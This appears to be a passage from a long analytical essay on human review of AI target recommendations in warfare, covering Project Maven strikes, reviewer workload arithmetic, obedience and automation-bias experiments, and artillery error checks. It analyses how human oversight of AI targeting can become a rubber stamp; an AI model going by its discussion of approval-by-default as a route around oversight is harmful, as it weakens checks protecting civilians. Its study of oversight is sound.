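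It is much harder to say whether Maven contributed to this, because the military keeps secret which strikes used it and the rules for strikes changed at around the same time. The Nation's *Death From Above* reports that the Trump administration declared much of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" about nine months before Maven arrived. U.S. forces could then attack anyone they judged to be a member of the armed group al-Shabaab, whether or not that person threatened the United States, and with less vetting by other agencies. The earlier rules had required near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would harm no civilians. Bot Mutiny notes that the administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. These changes could have increased strikes and civilian deaths even without AI.

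Maven's arrival date is also a poor guide to when people used it. Kraus writes that the special forces in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. Maven was therefore not in use for part of the "after" period. The forces later found it helpful at times, although more than half of its detections were wrong. The counts are uncertain too. According to a critique on Hiiraan Online, Airwars sometimes attributes a strike to the United States because a report mentioned "international partners", which could mean other forces in the country.

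The study therefore cannot show that Maven caused the rise. Its stated conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced civilian harm, is more modest, and the figures support it. They also don't rule out that the looser rules would have done more damage without Maven. The government relaxed its approval requirements within a year of introducing software meant to find more targets faster. Both changes push up the number of strikes, and weaker approval makes the resulting errors less likely to be caught.

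Even the military may be unable to tell which strikes used AI. In February 2024 an American strike in Iraq killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, on a night when U.S. forces attacked more than 85 targets. A senior official said at the time that Maven had helped identify the targets. When Airwars and The Independent asked about al-Rawi's death, U.S. Central Command first replied that there was no indication of AI in the targeting, and then that it had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those the official meant.

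### The van at Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of their surveillance was on the compound. According to Shabibi, who draws on Manson's book, Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men in a van and maimed a third, Barakat Ahmad Barakat, who said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The military maintained that they were enemy combatants who had ignored warning shots.

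NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) reconstructs the attack from a confidential Pentagon report, which NPR sued to obtain in redacted form. Troops watched the van drive 165 metres along the road towards the compound. An aircraft then fired warning shots 15 to 20 metres in front of it. NPR calculates that even at 15 miles an hour, the driver had two or three seconds to react on an unlit road before the attack. At that speed, the troops would have had about 25 seconds to watch the van cover the 165 metres and decide what it was.

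A pilot took explosions from the burning van as a sign that it carried weapons, but the report could not establish what had exploded. NPR found no evidence in the report that the men were combatants, other than the judgment troops made that night. An analyst had recommended an additional intelligence document on the men's status, if the intelligence supported one, but Central Command could find no record that anyone produced it. The military dismissed the claims of civilian casualties as not credible. It later opened a second review but never released the results.

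If Manson's account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle on the road, and people decided that it was hostile. Barisha therefore differs from Lavender, where reviewers accepted the software's identification. Maven drew attention to the vehicle when nobody had time to learn much about it. A commander with troops on the ground would understandably want that warning. But in artillery terms Maven had supplied a location, and people had to supply the description from a few seconds of movement in the dark.

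### The defence that people still decide

Military officers tend to answer criticism of these systems by saying that AI speeds up the analysis and people make the decision. Retired General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, said in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* that his command often left information unused because it had too few analysts. In the same article, David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, distinguishes AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it.

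This defence has considerable merit. Soldiers misidentified civilians long before they had AI, often for lack of information. Kraus mentions the 2021 drone strike in Kabul, which killed ten civilians and did not involve Maven. A member of the Maven team later argued that the civilians would have lived if the Pentagon had started using AI to analyse its drone video sooner. Nobody can know that, but software that detects a child in a courtyard could clearly save lives. If it also takes over sorting video and messages, people could have more time for each judgment.

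Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau, an Army information operations officer, gives a more detailed account in Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026), in which analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review the strike and a commander makes the final decision. On paper, that is more scrutiny than most calls for fire received.

However, three people may approve a target when only one of them has judged what it is. The lawyer considers whether the attack would be lawful if the analyst has identified the target correctly. The commander weighs the military value and the risk, assuming that the analyst and the lawyer have done their work. Each of them may be careful and competent, like the staff who clear a fire mission. But if the analyst has simply accepted the software's identification, nobody has judged what the target is. Fecteau has a similar worry,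 that operators will "validate model logic rather than independently challenge it". He also acknowledges that people reviewed and approved the strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026.

### How reviewers run out of time

Whether people get more time for each judgment depends on what an army does with the time it saves. The cell of roughly 20 people that matched the 2,000-strong one from the Iraq war belonged to the 18th Airborne Corps, which developed its version of Maven through exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that Army leaders then hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. By 2025, according to Airwars, the head of the agency then responsible for Maven was saying the system could already reach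 1,000 decisions an hour.

The fall from 2,000 people to 20 leaves far fewer people who handle a target before approval and might notice something odd. It doesn't mean that scrutiny fell a hundredfold, because much of the older work was collecting data and passing it along by hand, which Probasco describes as inefficient and prone to error. Staff whose main job is to raise doubts about targets can also be cut. The Pentagon has cut key staff who worked on protecting civilians and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work, according to Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*.

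Suppose 20 reviewers each work an eight-hour shift and the software sends them 1,000 target recommendations. They have 9.6 minutes for each target, so they don't need to review any in 20 seconds. But at that speed, one person could clear all 1,000 in about five and a half hours. A commander who sees 20-second reviews go through without trouble may conclude that one reviewer is enough, or that the software could send many more targets, and either change would leave less time for each review.

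The average of 9.6 minutes is also misleading, because agreeing is quicker than disagreeing. To approve, a reviewer reads the file and presses a button. A reviewer with doubts has to open the original images, find out how old they are, perhaps ask for a new one, and explain the delay. Suppose that a plain approval takes 2 minutes and an investigation takes 30. If N is the number of recommendations and x the number that reviewers investigate, then

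30x + 2(N − x) = 9,600, which gives x = (9,600 − 2N) / 28.

| Recommendations per shift | Average minutes each | Most that reviewers can investigate | Wrong recommendations, if one in ten is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.6 | 271 | 100 |
| 2,000 | 4.8 | 200 | 200 |
| 4,000 | 2.4 | 57 | 400 |
| 4,800 | 2.0 | 0 | 480 |

With 1,000 recommendations, the reviewers have time to investigate every wrong one, plus 171 correct ones that they doubted. With 2,000, they can catch every error only if they investigate none of the correct recommendations, which would require already knowing which ones were wrong. With 4,000, at least 343 wrong recommendations get through, however skilled and conscientious the reviewers are. With 4,800, a human still approves every file, but the reviewers don't have time to investigate any of them.

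In combat, targets arrive unevenly, and each has its own deadline. The Pentagon's chief AI officer stated in a sworn declaration, which Task & Purpose confirmed, that U.S. forces used AI to strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the 2026 war with Iran, an average of about one every three minutes. Planners may have reviewed many of those targets beforehand, without time pressure. In counterfire they cannot review targets in advance, and the whole process has only a minute or two, so a reviewer who asks a question loses the target just as one who refuses it does. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics raised the general problem of speed at a Washington hearing in September 2026.

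A reasonable reviewer would also learn to approve targets, because wrongly rejecting one can have worse consequences for the reviewer than wrongly approving one. If a reviewer rejects a real rocket launcher, it may fire on friendly troops within minutes, and everyone will know who let it go. If the reviewer approves a strike on a farm truck, the error may never come to light, because units often skip battle damage assessment.

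### Approval by default

A reviewer has even less to do if silence counts as consent. Artillery has long allowed this under decentralized control, where the fire support officer approves a mission by staying silent. Pre-cleared missions go further, since nobody outside the link between the sensor and the guns has to be told before the guns fire. Redmond wants brigades to do more of this, and approves of "detailed, permissive plans" that remove whole steps from the chain.

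Redmond, though, says a commander should trust the people at both ends of the link only after they have practised together and proved themselves in live-fire exercises. Planners also have to tell them which targets matter most, how to attack each kind, and how accurate and recent a report must be before anyone acts on it. In training, brigades often tried to connect a sensor directly to a battery without this preparation. More often they kept control centralized because they lacked that trust.

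An AI decision-support system could use the same principle by sending a target to the guns unless somebody objects within 30 seconds, or by letting one person approve a whole page of targets at once. Whether that is acceptable depends on what silence is taken to approve. Planners can settle questions about places and categories in advance, such as where fire is allowed and which kinds of target are worth a shell, but not whether a particular truck is a rocket launcher. In Redmond's two examples, the scouts have seen the target or the radar has tracked a shell coming from it, so the default only gives permission to fire. If an army extended the default to targets that software had picked out of satellite images, the guns could fire on a truck without anyone having judged what it was. The army might still call this decision support, since a reviewer could have objected, but in practice it would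 be hard to distinguish from an autonomous weapon system.

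## Choosing and placing the reviewer: what experiments show

An army that wants people to review AI target recommendations has to decide who the reviewers should be, where in the chain to put them, and whether they should work alone. Two groups of experiments are relevant to these choices. In the first, people pass on or carry out someone else's decision to hurt a stranger, much as an officer relays a call for fire or a crew fires the gun. In the second, people judge a machine's advice.

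No laboratory task reproduces a fire mission or a targeting cell. Most of the participants were civilians, the tasks were short, nobody died if they made a mistake, and no friendly troops came under enemy fire if they hesitated. The experiments can help compare one arrangement with another, but their percentages do not predict how a real unit would perform.

### When someone else presses the switch

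The oldest evidence comes from Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, who ran obedience experiments in 1961 and 1962. Each participant played a "teacher" who read word pairs to a "learner" strapped into a chair in the next room. For every wrong answer, the teacher had to press a switch that seemed to give the learner an electric shock, starting at 15 volts and rising in steps to 450. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. If the teacher hesitated, an experimenter in the room told them to continue. In the standard version, 25 of 40 participants continued to 450 volts.

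In another version, which looks more like an artillery chain, the participant only read out the words, and a second teacher, also an actor, pressed the switches. This time 37 of 40 participants stayed to the end. Milgram reports in *The Perils of Obedience* that they excused themselves by saying the man at the switch was responsible.

Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, went back to Milgram's records and analysed 21 of his 23 versions together, with 740 participants in all. These are some of the results:

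| Version | Participants who continued to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in the next room, silent | 26 of 40 |
| Learner in the next room, crying out (standard version) | 25 of 40 |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Participant holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Someone else presses the switches | 37 of 40 |
| Two fellow teachers urge the participant to go on | 29 of 40 |
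| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Participant chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 |

The participant who only read out the words was roughly in the position of a fire direction center (FDC), which contributes to an attack without choosing the target or firing the gun. A person who reviews AI recommendations could be in the same position if software picks the target and a crew attacks it.

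The figure of 37 comes from a single group of 40, in a version that changed two things. The participant no longer pressed the switch, and sat beside an apparently ordinary volunteer who was willing to press it. In Milgram's other versions with fellow teachers, their behaviour had a large effect on participants, so the volunteer's example may account for some of the increase. Haslam and colleagues still found an effect of indirectness after adjusting statistically for other differences between the versions, but they had only this one version to estimate it from.

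Distance from the learner mattered too. Participants were more reluctant when they were in the same room as the learner, but hearing the learner cry out through the wall made almost no difference. It is far from certain that this carries over to a targeting cell, but if it does, a video feed may not be enough to make a remote reviewer as reluctant as somebody standing near the target.

Psychologists still argue about what Milgram found. Haslam and colleagues point out that the experimenter often went well beyond the scripted prompts, and that many participants seem to have doubted the set-up. Participants have still obeyed in a milder version of the experiment. In Grzyb and Dolinski's *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025), the procedure stopped at 150 volts, and 36 of the 40 people in the usual role pressed all ten switches. That result supports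 Milgram's general finding about obedience, but not his finding about leaving the switch to somebody else.

Researchers also disagree about why people obeyed. Milgram thought they came to see themselves as instruments of the experimenter and stopped feeling responsible for what they did. Reicher and colleagues (2012), in *Working Toward the Experimenter*, argue instead that participants identified with the experimenter and worked to achieve his goals. The two explanations suggest different remedies for careless review. If Milgram is right, making reviewers feel that the decision is theirs should help. If Reicher and colleagues are right, a reviewer may feel fully responsible and still approve too readily, out of eagerness to protect friendly troops. Treating the catch of a wrong target as a success for the unit would then matter more.

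### Felt responsibility along a chain of command

Milgram mostly had to infer what people felt from their actions and later explanations. The psychologist Emilie Caspar and her co-workers have tried to measure those feelings. Their participants earn a little money by giving each other real, mildly painful shocks that everyone has agreed to.

In *Only giving orders?* (2018), Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard put 36 women into groups of three, who took turns as commander, agent and victim. In one condition, the agent decided 60 times whether to press a key that gave the victim a shock, and earned five cents for each shock. In the other, the commander decided and gave the agent an order, and both earned five cents for each shock. Afterwards the women rated how responsible they had felt. The average was 89% as an agent free to choose, 82% as a commander and 41% as an agent under orders.

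Because people may give answers that make them look good, the researchers also measured the sense of agency, the feeling that an act is one's own doing, indirectly. A tone followed each key press after 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds, and both commander and agent estimated the delay. In earlier experiments, people judged such delays shorter when they acted voluntarily, so a longer estimate suggests a weaker sense of agency. Agents estimated 437 milliseconds on average when they chose freely and 487 under orders. Commanders estimated 477 milliseconds when they gave the orders and 475 when they only watched.

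By this measure, the agent's sense of agency fell under orders and the commander's did not rise correspondingly. The time estimates are therefore evidence against assuming that when a gun crew feels less responsible, the officer who gave the order feels correspondingly more so, though the commanders' own ratings were high. Commanders also chose slightly more shocks than free agents did, 31.6 out of 60 against 29.2.

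A reviewer may be more like an intermediary, who receives a decision and passes it on, than a commander. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022) compared the two roles in studies of 40 and 48 people. Intermediaries relayed the experimenter's order to a third person, who pressed a button to carry it out. They rated their own responsibility at about 56% in both studies, while commanders rated theirs between 76% and 86%.

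The researchers collected delay estimates only in the second study, and these did not differ between commanders and intermediaries. Only 28 people gave usable estimates, so the researchers could have missed a small difference. But the ratings differed by 20 points or more, which suggests that the two measures capture different things, as Caspar and her co-workers accept. It would be unwise to use the delay estimates alone to decide where a reviewer should sit.

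Brain scans from the first study showed a weaker response to the victim's pain in intermediaries than in people who had freely chosen and pressed the button themselves. However, the researchers had only 23 usable scans, and the people who pressed the button came from an earlier experiment.

In each study, ten intermediaries refused to pass on at least some of the orders to give a shock. At least a minority of people can therefore act as a check even when they feel less responsible, though these results come from a laboratory, where refusing has very few consequences.

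In some rounds of the 2022 studies, a robot rather than a person pressed the button on the commander's order. Commanders in the second study felt more responsible with the robot (86% against 76%), while the first study found no clear difference. In both studies the robot was carrying out a human decision. Neither tested the arrangement used in AI decision support, where the machine proposes the decision and a person passes it on.

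### Soldiers who are used to orders

Reviewers in a targeting cell would mostly be soldiers, who may respond to orders differently from students. In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) had 38 junior officer cadets and 39 civilian students decide freely whether to give shocks in one condition and follow orders in the other, and again had them estimate the delays. As usual, the civilians had a weaker sense of agency under orders. The cadets showed no difference, because their sense of agency was already low when they chose freely. Whether an officer or a civilian gave the orders did not affect the results.

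A second study compared 28 junior cadets, 30 senior cadets and 27 privates. The privates resembled the junior cadets, while the senior cadets looked more like the civilians, with a stronger sense of agency when they were free to choose.

There is only thin evidence that officer training restores the sense of agency that military life weakens. Caspar and colleagues compared different people at one moment rather than following the same people through training. When choosing freely, the senior cadets differed clearly from the privates but not from the junior cadets, which is the comparison that matters most for training. The researchers did check whether the cadets with the strongest sense of agency were simply the ones who stayed, and found that those who stayed had a lower sense of agency than those who left.

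In *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, a 2025 brain-imaging study, officer cadets had a weaker sense of agency than civilians when they disobeyed orders, even when they did so to spare the victim. The study suggests that disobeying may be a more complex decision for cadets, one for which they do not take full authorship.

These results give some reason, though not a strong one, to avoid giving the review to the most junior people in the cell. They also suggest a simple precaution, which is to have the reviewer record what the object is on a form that lists "military", "civilian" and "cannot tell" as equally ordinary answers. If a cell treats approval as normal and rejection as defiance, rejecting a target resembles disobedience, and such a form would at least avoid that. No experiment described here has tested one.

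### Judging a machine's advice

The second group of experiments concerns two opposite errors. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should cast doubt on it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to favour one's own judgment over a machine's advice, even when the machine is known to be more reliable.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment. The researchers tested 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were aged 25 or under and had some university education. The public results came from a survey of 9,000 adults that Horowitz and Kahn ran in 2022 and published in 2024. In that survey, people with a little knowledge of AI were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and those with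 more knowledge were better calibrated.

The participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten more rounds in which they saw a partly obscured aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds and gave an answer. In most rounds they then received advice, either from an AI or from a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still undergoing testing. Whether the advice was right varied at random.

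The main result comes from the five easier rounds, in which a careful person could see the correct answer. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, knowledge of AI and other differences. These rates appear to include rounds in which the person had already given the wrong answer and had nothing to change. If so, both groups gave up correct answers to follow wrong advice more often than these rates indicate.

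Cadets therefore followed bad advice less than half as often as the public, but the reason is unclear. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remains in the figures adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds give only a rough idea of a person's skill. The two groups also differed in nationality and took the test three years apart, and AI became much more familiar in that time.

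Colin Holbrook and colleagues found much heavier reliance in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants tried to tell enemy combatants from civilians under uncertainty and decided whether to kill, and then a robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decisions, and their accuracy fell substantially.

The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. The gap may have arisen because participants in the West Point study could check the wings and tail against a guide in the easier rounds, whereas Holbrook's participants had much less to check the robot against. If so, what the screen shows may matter as much as the reviewer's character.

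Experiments with soldiers are scarce. Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence of automation bias in a military population. In earlier work with American military samples, Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow mostly studied attitudes. Respondents trusted AI in principle but took a conservative view of how armies should use and oversee it.

### Trusting the label

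Cadets were also more likely to change their answers when the instructions said the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when they said it was still being tested (4.6%). Among the public, the rates were nearly the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Both groups responded to AI and human advisers with little difference, so some of what looks like automation bias may be ordinary willingness to take advice.

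Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response to the description as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Giving more weight to a system that has passed its tests is sensible, but the cadets could not check the claim that the adviser was "extensively tested", and in this experiment that adviser was no more likely to be right than the other one.

The same could happen in a unit. The Army manual gives a false location rate for the Q-53 radar that is far too low for the short-range mode. An officer trained to respect test results might have been misled by that figure more than a careless officer who had never read it. This kind of training helps only if the army keeps the descriptions accurate, including the conditions under which they hold.

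Bad approvals can result from standing procedures as well as individual bias. Kahn and colleagues note that these procedures may require people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. They think early reports that Lavender's reviewers had only seconds per target were probably incorrect, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If so, the reviewers could have followed their instructions perfectly and still approved many wrong targets.

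### Rejecting good advice

Reviewers can also be too suspicious. Kahn and colleagues cite the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew rejected the identification.

They report this error, algorithm aversion, in 44.4% of the cadets' rounds and 45.1% of the public's, against automation bias in 3.9% and 9.0%. The gap may not mean that aversion is far more common, because the cadets' analysis seems to include every easier round with AI advice, whether or not the advice contradicted the cadet. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and in about four-ninths of them the advice came from an AI. That makes roughly 524 rounds, close to the 516 in the published analysis.

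The AI would have been right in about half of these, or 258. Kahn and colleagues counted 229 cases of algorithm aversion, nearly nine-tenths of the 258. They defined a case as any in which the advice was right and the cadet did not change the answer. But a cadet who had already identified the aircraft correctly had no reason to change it, so many of the 229 cases are probably correct answers that the AI confirmed.

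This is an inference from the published counts. The researchers say their measure cannot fully separate cadets' distrust of the system from confidence in their first answers. The experiment therefore gives no usable estimate of how often cadets rejected a correction they needed, and it does not show that soldiers are generally too sceptical of machines.

An army that tries to reduce automation bias should measure wrong rejections as well as wrong approvals. A unit could eliminate wrong approvals by rejecting everything, and a course that makes reviewers more suspicious may simply lead them to reject more recommendations, including correct ones.

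### Whether to answer before seeing the machine's answer

An artillery observer is the first in the chain to form a view of the target, whereas a person reviewing an AI recommendation usually starts with the software's answer. One remedy would be to show the reviewer the image and ask what it contains before revealing that answer.

In the aircraft experiment, everyone answered before seeing the machine's answer, and some still abandoned a correct one, so committing to a view first does not prevent automation bias. It may reduce it, but neither this experiment nor Holbrook's can show whether it does, because neither had a comparison group that saw the machine's answer from the start.

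A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, offers some indirect support for having reviewers answer first. It found that the best measures against automation bias make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can make misplaced trust more likely. Answering first is one way to make reviewers look at the evidence, and it also leaves a record. If a reviewer writes "farm truck" and then approves the target as a rocket launcher 10 seconds later, the unit can find out why.

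Getting a reviewer's judgment before showing the software's is harder in a targeting cell than in a laboratory. In the aircraft task, the advice could be "friendly" or "enemy", so participants could not guess it in advance. A queue of target recommendations contains only objects that the software has classified as targets, so the reviewer already knows the software's answer. To keep the first judgment independent, the cell would have to hide the label and mix in images that the software had not flagged. Reviewing the extra images would take time, though a unit could also use them to test its reviewers.

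The extra time would be acceptable for targets that a staff prepares hours ahead. In the earlier example of 20 reviewers and 1,000 recommendations, an extra minute on each would take up about a tenth of the reviewers' time. Counterfire is too urgent to allow it. Since a radar detection gives the reviewer no object to identify, the reviewer can more usefully make an independent check of what surrounds the point and how recently anyone looked.

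Real reviewers could do worse than the participants in the aircraft experiment. The advice in that experiment was wrong about half the time, an error rate no army would knowingly accept from a targeting system. According to Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review, which Kahn and colleagues cite, people make more automation bias errors with a system that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A more accurate system would send reviewers fewer wrong targets, but they might catch a smaller share of them.

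The experiment also covered only errors people made by following wrong advice, not things they missed because the machine didn't mention them. If a file correctly identifies three army trucks but leaves out the farmhouse beside them, the reviewer may miss the farmhouse too. Asking the reviewer "what else is in this picture?" before showing the file might help, since they would have to search the whole image.

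### What training can and cannot be credited with

The West Point cadets knew more about AI than the public did, and were also more doubtful about its accuracy. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than people, while the public leaned towards agreeing. These results do not show that teaching soldiers about AI makes them better reviewers.

But within the analysis, being a West Point cadet predicted whether someone would follow bad advice, while knowledge of AI and attitudes towards it did not. The academy's teaching may have had an effect that the short quiz on AI did not pick up. The difference might also come from how the academy selects its students, or from how seriously future officers take a target identification task. Finding out would require assigning soldiers at random to different kinds of training and testing them afterwards, preferably on the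 software they will use.

In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) make a philosophical case for broader training. They argue that no rule book can list everything that matters in a decision to use force, and that armies should develop the character and judgment of the people who use systems they cannot fully understand. They also suggest treating judgment as a finite resource, which would be a reason to limit how many decisions one person makes in a shift.

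In one of their examples, software flags a man as a threat, and a person who reviews the video sees that he is unarmed. Reviewers are there to catch such errors, but the experiments suggest that some people would miss this one after the software had called the man a threat.

Training also cannot make up for an impossible task. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues held workshops in which small groups checked an AI's marking of student tests. The groups had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Others concentrated on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses. The workshops show how conscientious people may cope with too much to review, though they were not an experiment and did not involve weapons. In a targeting cell, reviewers who concentrated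 on borderline cases would pass high-scoring targets with little scrutiny, including any that the AI had confidently misidentified.

Faas and colleagues use four conditions for effective oversight, taken from earlier work by Sterz and others. The overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct (they must not be exhausted, for instance), and the motivation to do the job properly. Training mostly improves knowledge and perhaps motivation. The other two conditions depend on the reviewer's authority and working hours, which commanders decide.

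### Whether a second reviewer helps

Adding a second reviewer should catch more errors if the two work independently. For example, if each misses 20% of wrong recommendations, together they would miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%.

The benefit depends on that independence. Suppose the second reviewer can see that the first has approved the target, and half the time simply agrees. The pair then misses 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 12% of errors. Or suppose that each reviewer relaxes because the other is there. If each now misses about 45% of errors, the pair misses 0.45² ≈ 20%, which is no better than the original single reviewer.

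None of the experiments described here had two people review the same recommendation, so it is unclear how much reviewers would relax if they shared the task. It is reasonable to worry that they would, given the lower responsibility ratings of Caspar's intermediaries and the excuses of Milgram's participants who left the switch to somebody else. But when two fellow teachers refused to go on in Milgram's experiment, 36 of the 40 participants refused as well, so a reviewer who voices doubt might make it much easier for another to object.

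A second reviewer also increases the share of real targets wrongly rejected. If each reviewer independently rejects 10% of real targets and either can block an attack, the pair will reject 1 − 0.9² = 19% of them. With the same number of staff, each reviewer also has half as much time per target, and that alone may make each less careful than a single reviewer would be.

A second reviewer is most likely to add care if both reviewers work from the original images and record their answers before seeing each other's. Having the second reviewer check the first one's finished file would take less time, but the second reviewer would then start from a colleague's conclusion, which repeats the problem of starting from the software's.

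## Checking the firing data before the gun fires

Artillery units have long had a second person check their work, mostly the numbers. Between the observer's report and the shot, several people repeat the data, plot it or recalculate it, because one wrong digit can put a shell on friendly troops or on a village. How well these checks catch errors depends largely on where each checker gets the information.

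In the invented mission from earlier, the observer reports three trucks at grid 230 420. The guns are at grid 170 340, so the fire direction center (FDC) calculates a range of 10 kilometres and a direction of 655 mils.

### From the radio to the gun

The fire direction center (FDC) reads back each of the three transmissions in the call for fire. If it repeats a digit of the location wrongly, the observer hears the mistake and corrects it. The U.S. Marine Corps teaches observers who have sent a wrong figure to announce "correction" and send the whole transmission again, so that the FDC never has to fit a new number into an old message. Readback catches mistakes in speaking, hearing and writing down, but not in reading the map, because an observer who misreads the map and sends "234 420" will hear the same grid repeated and think it correct.

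The fire direction center (FDC) then tells the observer how it will attack the target, in a transmission called the "message to observer." The FDC may choose a different shell or fuze from the one the observer wanted. The observer reads the message back and can object if the change does not suit the target. The message does not have to repeat the target's location, so a wrong grid that went unnoticed in the first readback can go unnoticed in this one too.

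The FDC also plots the target against safety limits. On a training range, these mark the area where shells may land. In war, they come from friendly positions and from the restrictions that staff apply during clearance of fires. Suppose the limits in the invented mission allow directions from 600 to 720 mils and ranges from 8.5 to 11 kilometres. If somebody swaps two digits and plots 230 402, the direction is 783 mils, which is outside the limits, so the FDC can see the mistake. If somebody plots 234 420, the direction is 687 mils and the range is 10.2 kilometres. Both are well inside the limits, so the FDC can't catch the mistake this way, and the shells land 400 metres from the trucks.

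For the second computation, another person or computer works out the gun settings separately and compares the results. The U.S. Army manual on observed fire has the battalion FDC monitor all the fire nets and back up the batteries' own calculations. A battalion team that has heard the observer on the radio can start from the original message rather than from the battery's notes. *FM 6-40*, a U.S. Army gunnery manual, has the FDC write down the range and the deflection (the sideways setting for the gun's sight) that it measures from its chart, which gives a second person figures to compare. This check catches errors in arithmetic and in using the tables, but it doesn't catch a wrong location that both teams received from the same observer.

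At the battery, the officer in charge of the guns reads back the fire commands, and a supervisor checks what the crew has set. For many howitzers, the propellant comes in a set of bags, and the crew adjusts the charge by removing some of them. A full set for a 105 mm howitzer has seven bags, so for "charge 4" the crew takes out three, and the supervisor can check the charge by counting the bags removed. These checks catch a gun that has been set or loaded differently from its orders, but the crew cannot tell whether the orders are right for the target.

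### What a 100-mil error does

A circle has 6,400 mils, so 100 mils is one sixty-fourth of it. At a range of 10 kilometres the full circle measures 2π × 10,000 ≈ 62,830 metres, and

62,830 / 64 ≈ 980 metres.

The Marine handout's rule of thumb gives 1,000 metres, which is slightly too much because the rule rounds the width of a mil at a distance of 1,000 metres up from about 98 centimetres to one metre.

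In the invented mission, a gun set to 755 mils instead of 655 would drop its shells almost a kilometre south-east of the trucks, even if everything else was right. A second computation would expose the mistake if the FDC made it in its arithmetic. If the crew made it while setting the sight, the FDC's two computations would still agree, and only the check at the gun could find it. A setting of 755 is outside the safety limits, so anyone who compared it with them would notice the mistake. A setting of 705 is within the limits but would still move the shells about 490 metres.

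### Independent errors and shared errors

Suppose one mission in 100 contains an error and a check catches 90% of errors. Then one mission in 1,000 (0.01 × 0.1) goes ahead with an error. A second check that is equally good and fully independent of the first would cut this to one in 10,000.

That arithmetic assumes the checker has a fair chance of noticing every error. If the errors are in the observer's coordinates and the checker starts from the same coordinates, the check catches none of them. The error rate stays at one in 100, while the unit may well believe it is one in 1,000.

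In practice some errors lie in the information that all the checkers share and others do not. If s is the shared fraction and k the number of checks, the proportion of missions that go ahead with an error is

0.01 × [s + (1 − s) × 0.1^k].

| Errors in shared information | Wrong missions per 100,000 with one check | With two checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 |
| One in five | 280 | 208 |
| Half | 550 | 505 |
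| All | 1,000 | 1,000 |

When half the errors are shared, the second check prevents only 45 wrong missions in 100,000. The second checker would do more good by getting the target's location from another source.

People checking the same thing don't always realise that they share a source. In 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket, Massachusetts, about 17 miles from the position its instruments showed. Johnson, Shea and Holloway explain how several checks failed together in *The Role of Trust and Interaction in Global Positioning System Related Accidents*. About half an hour after the ship left port, its GPS lost contact with the satellites and began estimating the position from speed and heading. The master required the officers to plot the position on a chart by hand, which should have revealed the drift. But they plotted positions taken from the GPS, so the chart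 matched the display. The ship also had a separate radio navigation system. According to Johnson and colleagues, each officer assumed that the others were consulting different sources and so felt free to rely on the GPS.

### Wrong charges and short rounds

The cause of an artillery accident often takes months to establish, and early reports may not show which check failed. In March 2002, two howitzer shells fired in training at Fort Drum, New York, landed about a mile and a half short of their target, near a tent where soldiers were eating breakfast. The soldiers were about 200 yards from the edge of the intended target area, according to the Associated Press' *Army Training Accident Kills Soldier*. Two soldiers died, according to AccessWDUN's *Second soldier dies after artillery shell accident near mess tent* (2002).

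Neither report gives a cause. A wrong range from the FDC, a wrong elevation on the gun or too little propellant could each make a shell fall short, and the army has a different check against each. Two shells landing short together might suggest a repeated mistake rather than one defective round, but that is a guess. The accident is evidence that the checks as a whole can fail, but it doesn't show that readback or recomputation failed.

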